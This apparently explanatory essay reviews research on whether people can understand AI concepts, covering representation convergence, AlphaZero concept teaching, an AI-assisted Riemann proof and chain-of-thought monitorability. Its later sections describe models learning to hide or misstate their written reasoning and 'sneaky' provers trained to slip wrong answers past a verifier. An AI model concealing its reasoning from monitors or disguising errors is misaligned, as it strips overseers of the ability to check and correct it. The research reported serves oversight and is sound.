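Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. A philosopher there could use Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond what the inhabitants could conceive. The conclusion would be false, because the inhabitants could never understand general relativity. Deutsch would reply that nobody has shown adults to be in a similar position. But Nagel's example shows that a mind's inability to make sense of a further concept is poor evidence that no such concept exists. Davidson's argument also allows for partial failures of translation, so it is consistent with an AGI that is mostly translatable but has a few ideas humans could not understand.

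People already exchange messages with AIs that learned from human writing, so Davidson's case of a wholly untranslatable language doesn't arise for them. Quine's problem applies just as much to two neighbours who grew up speaking English, so it gives no special reason to doubt that people can understand an AI. Wittgenstein's and Nagel's arguments apply to some topics more than others. A language model has learned from many examples how people use the word "hungry", but it has never eaten and may have no experiences at all. It is better placed to discuss mortgages, which people understand mainly through rules and numbers. None of the four arguments settles whether people could understand an idea that an AI had developed itself and that human writing has no word for.

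### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test something like Minsky's prediction on today's neural networks. A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two networks' lists may differ in length, so researchers check whether the same inputs have similar representations in both. For each photograph, they find the ten others whose lists are closest to its own in each network. If the two sets of ten for a photograph of a beagle have three photographs in common, the beagle photograph scores 0.3. The average over all photographs is the networks' nearest-neighbour score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

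*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision networks in this way. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly. The researchers then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. The researchers proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

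One of their explanations, which is close to sparseness, is that training favours simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than there are ways for a large network to fit its data. Another is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so networks that can do many things have fewer ways to differ.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which every kind of sensor records every event without losing anything. Some common training methods lead a network to give two observations, a and b, a similarity close to

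log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often they occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. Suppose that rain and umbrellas are each present 1 per cent of the time and are present together 0.5 per cent of the time. The fraction is then 50, whereas for two unrelated things it would be 1, with a logarithm of zero. Pictures and words would record the same frequencies, so a network trained on either would end up with the same similarities. For colours, this roughly works in practice. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from photographs and another from text, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

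Real pictures and words lose different information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a total eclipse. The best match between language and vision was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for random choice, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation.

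### Later tests

Part of the original evidence turned out to be an effect of network size. On some measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher even if they have nothing in common. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced.

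They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place as neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's pupil.

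Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours depended on using a small set of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, there may be only a few cars, so both networks place the same ones nearest to a given photograph of a car. Among millions, the vision network's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items. As the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the larger number of items does not fully explain the fall. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language held steady as the set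 grew. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

In a test of 55 language models, recent models that did better on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks matched vision networks less closely than the earlier trend with ability predicted. Longer captions improved the match, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even with 500-word captions, agreement on the full ordering of similarities was only 51 to 58 per cent of the level that two good vision networks reached with each other. Missing information in the captions therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

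A third group, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), separated the scale of a comparison from what is being compared in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They joined all 1,024 items in each network by the set of links with the shortest total length. These links reflect the layout of the whole set, not just which items are nearest neighbours. Across the same 204 pairs, better language models tended to share more of these links with vision networks, just as they tended to share more nearest neighbours. The researchers then reduced the value of shared links whose lengths differed. On a lenient setting, where a 10 per cent difference reduced a link's value by about 9 per cent, the scores kept more than 80 per cent of their original level. On a strict setting, where a 1 per cent difference reduced a link's value by 63 per cent, they kept less than 6 per cent.

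The low score alone is not surprising, because two competent surveyors' maps might also do badly on the strict test. It matters more that the advantage of more capable models shrank as the test became stricter, since the hypothesis predicts that better models agree more. The study by You and colleagues also used the original 1,024 items, so it did not test whether the broad structure the models share would persist among millions of pictures.

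*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models can have similar representations but reason differently. On hard problems, the models' attention spreads thinly over the text, which makes their representations more alike. The shared representations contain information relevant to the task, but the models don't use it.

A version of Quine's problem reappears inside the network. Suppose a pattern occurs whenever a network is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a fox at dusk. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the network makes mistakes about foxes, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve it. Finding the same pattern in a second network would not help, because both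 readings would fit there too. The paper suggests looking instead at what the system uses the representation for.

### Networks and brains

Comparisons with brains are more relevant to whether people and AI share concepts, and the results are mixed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined the dimensions along which 162 vision networks arrange pictures of objects, and scored each dimension by how widely other networks shared it. The more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects, and at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. Further training to make networks more human-like also made eight out of nine of them more like other networks. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*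 (2026) found a similar link using human brain scans. The vision networks that matched the brain best also resembled one another most and performed best on new data.

Better performance does not always make neural networks more like brains. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that networks' resemblance to primate vision stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, as their accuracy reached or passed human level. They suggest that the most accurate networks may use visual strategies that primates don't. If the same happened in other fields, AI systems could become harder to understand as they overtook people.

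Resembling the brain seems to help models with language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. These models did substantially worse on a set of more than 200 language tasks than otherwise similar models that matched the brain better. But human brains produced language, so resembling the brain may not help with subjects that people did not invent.

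Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain this mixture of agreement and difference without assuming a single best representation. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that a creature can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they cannot see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems share representations where they have similar senses, goals and limits, and differ elsewhere. A bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not see the world as a person does. They also argue that many differences between systems are systematic. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on shape. The Platonic view instead treats differences between systems as mostly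 errors that will disappear as the systems improve.

Minsky's economics is compatible with this view, because he expected shared ideas to come from shared limits. The two views differ over how many ideas depend on limits that every intelligent system faces. Present networks are a poor test of that, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the tasks, and two networks may agree for that reason. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers often aim for human-like systems. A fairer test would use systems that learned without human examples, such as game programs that train only by playing against themselves. People invented those games, but the programs have to develop their own ideas about how to win. The section "How well people understand what AI systems find and say" covers whether people can learn such ideas.

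## How well people understand what AI systems find and say

Today's AI systems find things that people did not know, so researchers can test directly how well people understand these findings. A person may fail to follow an AI system because it works too fast, because the person has to hold too much in memory or lacks a concept, or because the system misstates how it reached its answer. Slowing the AI down, as Aaronson imagines, would help only with the problem of speed.

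### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, Hassabis and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

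AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a search compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights that combines those numbers into a single score. They looked for weights that scored AlphaZero's chosen continuation higher at each move than the continuations it rejected. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison. They kept each concept simple by setting as many weights as possible to zero. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

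Many of the resulting candidates stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the teacher on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained this pupil on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from grandmasters' games could, because otherwise it might not be new to people. About 17 candidates in every 1,000 passed both filters.

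Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
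|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it two squares further along the diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn hadn't moved.

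The grandmasters already knew how to provoke a weakness and when to consider giving up a queen. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions, whereas AlphaZero combines ideas more freely and gives less weight to the value of the pieces. The grandmasters therefore lacked something closer to a concept than to speed or memory, and a few examples seem to have partly made up for it. This supports premise 5, that the effort of understanding is bearable, at least for ideas of this kind. It does not support premise 4, because the grandmasters learned from examples and did not simulate AlphaZero.

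The experiment was small, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The grandmasters may also have learned only to distrust natural-looking moves, which would have helped with any puzzle from AlphaZero's games. The researchers ruled this out for the AI pupil by comparing it with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The first filter also kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so the results provide little evidence about the concepts it removed, some of which may have been useful but hard to teach.

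A study of another chess network gives reason to expect harder cases. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. People may still be able to learn what the network uses there instead, since the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught also came from late layers.

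### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues could not fully describe the ideas they taught. They warned that their descriptions might miss some of the depth, and that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one. They suggested that a truly new concept might need a new word.

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, also helped develop a way of adding words to a language model. A model stores each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave a model an extra word with its own list and trained only that list, on examples of what the word was supposed to mean. When the examples were flattering replies, for instance, including the new word in a request made the model flatter the user. The method also worked for incorrect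 answers, reply length and some more complex concepts.

The models could sometimes explain the new words in English. One described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such explanations by putting them in a prompt and checking whether they produced the same behaviour as the word itself. Some explanations worked because they contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on a model.

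Passing this test therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation conveys the concept to a person. Someone could use a machine-only synonym to control the model and still misunderstand the concept it stands for in the model, much as Juba and Sudan's user can get correct answers through an interpreter without sharing the server's meanings. People also already understand flattery and short answers, so a harder test would be to coin a word for an unfamiliar idea, like the one in the bishop puzzle, and see whether it helped people learn that idea.

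### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. For example, about 279 trillion primes lie below 10¹⁶, and the estimate would be off by less than about 150 million.

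On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed the proof within a day, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Human experts might have needed months or years to review a conventional paper on such a difficult problem.

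Lean's checker applies fixed rules to one step at a time, like Turing's clerk, and doesn't have to understand the overall argument. People still have to check that the final statement matches what Riemann meant, but Lean's library expresses the hypothesis in a few lines. Someone can therefore be confident that the theorem is true without knowing why. Neal McBurnett, who describes in *After the heroes* (2026) how he checked other AI proofs, admits that he understood none of the proofs.

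A much smaller example shows the difference between checking a result and grasping why it holds. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 1² + 2², 13 is 2² + 3², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². The general rule is:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by multiplying out both sides, but the check doesn't explain where the rule came from. One explanation uses complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. Multiplying two complex numbers also multiplies their distances from zero, and the rule expresses this fact in terms of squared distances. Someone who knows this explanation can work out the rule again after forgetting it and look for similar rules elsewhere.

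Mathematicians do not yet have this kind of explanation for the Riemann proof. Alpöge said it draws on "an astounding amount of mathematics" that he is still trying to absorb. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge does know something about how the search went. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, under his guidance, the search began in a simpler setting and moved to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other mathematicians can start from this account, but they could know how the proof was found and still not understand it.

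### How long the proof needs to be

Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said that Claude's attempt was "slop" and ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the release, he said the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had deliberately aimed for length because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of the material was unnecessary.

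A much shorter Lean version appeared on 25 November. It had 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore did not need to be nearly as long as the first version. At ten words a line, someone who could read Lean as fast as ordinary prose for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the original and about a week to read the shorter version. Real study would take far longer, and readers would also need to know the library results that the proof uses.

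Mathematicians have also produced enormous proofs without AI. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and filled more than 10,000 journal pages. Specialists have since spent decades writing a shorter, more orderly version. Readers of the classification at least started with papers that people had written for other people, each with an introduction and a stated purpose.

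The Riemann proof may not contain any radically new concepts. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, the Fields medalist Terence Tao said that solving a problem of this kind would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search for chess moves. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated his map of the proof automatically. Even Alpöge has not absorbed the whole argument, so it is too early to rule out an unfamiliar idea in it.

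So far, the obstacle seems to be the amount of material rather than Claude's speed or a concept that people cannot form. As of early December 2026, this counts against premise 5, although the shorter version suggests that understanding the proof will take less work in the future. The case also illustrates the weakness of premise 4, since a person could correctly follow every instruction in Lean's checker and finish knowing only that the hypothesis was true.

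### AI proofs that people unpacked quickly

Mathematicians understood an earlier AI result on the same subject, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, much faster. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x to a fixed power of x, with an exponent below 1 but not necessarily close to 1/2. OpenAI released the proof in early October 2026 among hundreds of other results, and human experts had worked through it by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which contrasts it with other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

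People also quickly simplified the AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a set of yes/no choices can meet every condition on a list. Each condition gives a required answer for up to three of the choices, and at least one of those choices must match. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve the puzzle multiplies by at least some fixed factor with each extra choice. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released methods, found by their AI systems, whose running time grows more slowly than that. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

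One likely reason is that the central idea was an algorithm. Readers can run an algorithm on a small puzzle, see what each part contributes, and look for parts they can replace. The Riemann proof has also been public for only about two weeks, so the comparison doesn't show that the proof will stay obscure. But the refutation shows that human experts can fail to solve a problem for many years and then improve on a solution within a week of seeing it. This supports the argument, made in defence of premise 5, that explanations can be much shorter than the searches behind them.

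### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, before any of these three proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician Michael Harris had made a similar point in June, writing in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding".

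A list of solved problems used to be a good proxy for how much mathematicians had learned, because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always had to understand something new and could usually explain it to colleagues. An AI system can now deliver the solution without anyone gaining that understanding, so the list is no longer a good proxy.

The medallists' statement is about what mathematicians should value, and is not evidence that they can't understand AI proofs. Tao has proposed that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he particularly values giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". His proposal makes sense only if people can eventually understand many of the results that AI systems find.

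Many people want to understand what AI systems find. The number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the Riemann proof nearly overfilled a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that surprised its opponent, Lee Sedol, and the commentators in 2016. Go players have since studied such programs closely and adopted several of their opening moves.

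### Reading a model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it seems much easier to understand than 17 million lines of Lean. It is usually in ordinary language that people can read at normal speed.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates several properties that are easy to confuse:

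- **Legibility.** A person can read and follow the reasoning.
- **Coverage.** The text contains all the reasoning that the model needed to produce its answer.
- **Faithfulness.** The text reflects the reasoning that actually led to the answer.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. If it writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408", a reader can check each step. If it writes only "408", the text is legible but has poor coverage. Now suppose the prompt contained the answer, and the model copied it and then wrote out the multiplication. The text would be legible and look complete but be unfaithful. The measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* assess only legibility and coverage, so they would not detect this.

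On hard problems, the text a model writes should show some of its reasoning, because a transformer can do only so much in a single pass and has to write down intermediate steps to do more. A model that can do more in a single pass has to write fewer of these steps.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what their chain of thought shows. Neither ability directly measures how easy a model is to monitor, but both affect how much a reader can learn from the text. The researchers found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can increase its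 control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text from other models. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. It defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods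 cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

These results concern what models can leave out of their written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write an honest account of its reasoning, just as a person who can do a sum mentally may still show the working. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect for this purpose. But readers who rely on the text have less and less assurance that the model could not easily have left out the important part.

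*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning might not last and describes several ways training could damage it. Reinforcement learning could move a model's writing away from the human text it first learned from. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it whether or not it matches how the model decides. Rewarding only the final answer could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer. Even developers who use the reasoning only to find and fix flaws in their training might gradually select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

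In this case the obstacle is incomplete or unfaithful reporting. People already have most of the concepts and can read quickly enough, so slowing the model down would not help. This does not affect the first three premises, but it weakens the conclusion that communication between people and AI is tractable. A reader who cannot rely on the text has to study the network's internal numbers instead, where speed and memory are again obstacles.

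### Training for legibility

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with school-level maths problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answers could make its written solutions harder to follow. They therefore devised a training game based on the idea of a weak verifier checking a stronger prover:

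1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. This supports premise 5 because it suggests that developers can make a stronger system's work easier for people to check without anyone tracing its internal steps. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so learning what convinces a reader can also help a model disguise a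 wrong answer.

The game also requires a compromise between accuracy and legibility. Suppose a model can write in two styles. With a terse style, it gets 90 per cent of the problems right, but the verifier accepts only 60 per cent of the correct solutions. With a careful style, it gets 80 per cent right, and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of those. If the model earns a reward only for solutions that are both correct and accepted, it earns one on 54 per cent of problems with the terse style and 76 per cent with the careful style. Training will favour the careful style, even though it is ten percentage points less accurate.

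Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One model, the solver, finds the answer and does not change during the game. The other learns to translate the solver's solution into a form that a verifier can check. In the example above, the solver could keep its 90 per cent accuracy while the translator learned the careful style. In experiments, this arrangement improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but studies with human readers are still needed to measure the improvement. Part of the original loss may also have occurred because the earlier provers had no chance to reason before writing their solutions.

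A good translation would make the answer easier to check, but it might not show how the solver found it, because the translator has only the written solution and the solver may not have written down all of its reasoning. Translation is also much harder for research mathematics than for school problems. When Claude tried to put the Riemann proof into ordinary prose, it produced the 60,000 pages that Alpöge decided not to publish. He plans to write a readable version himself once he has simplified the argument.
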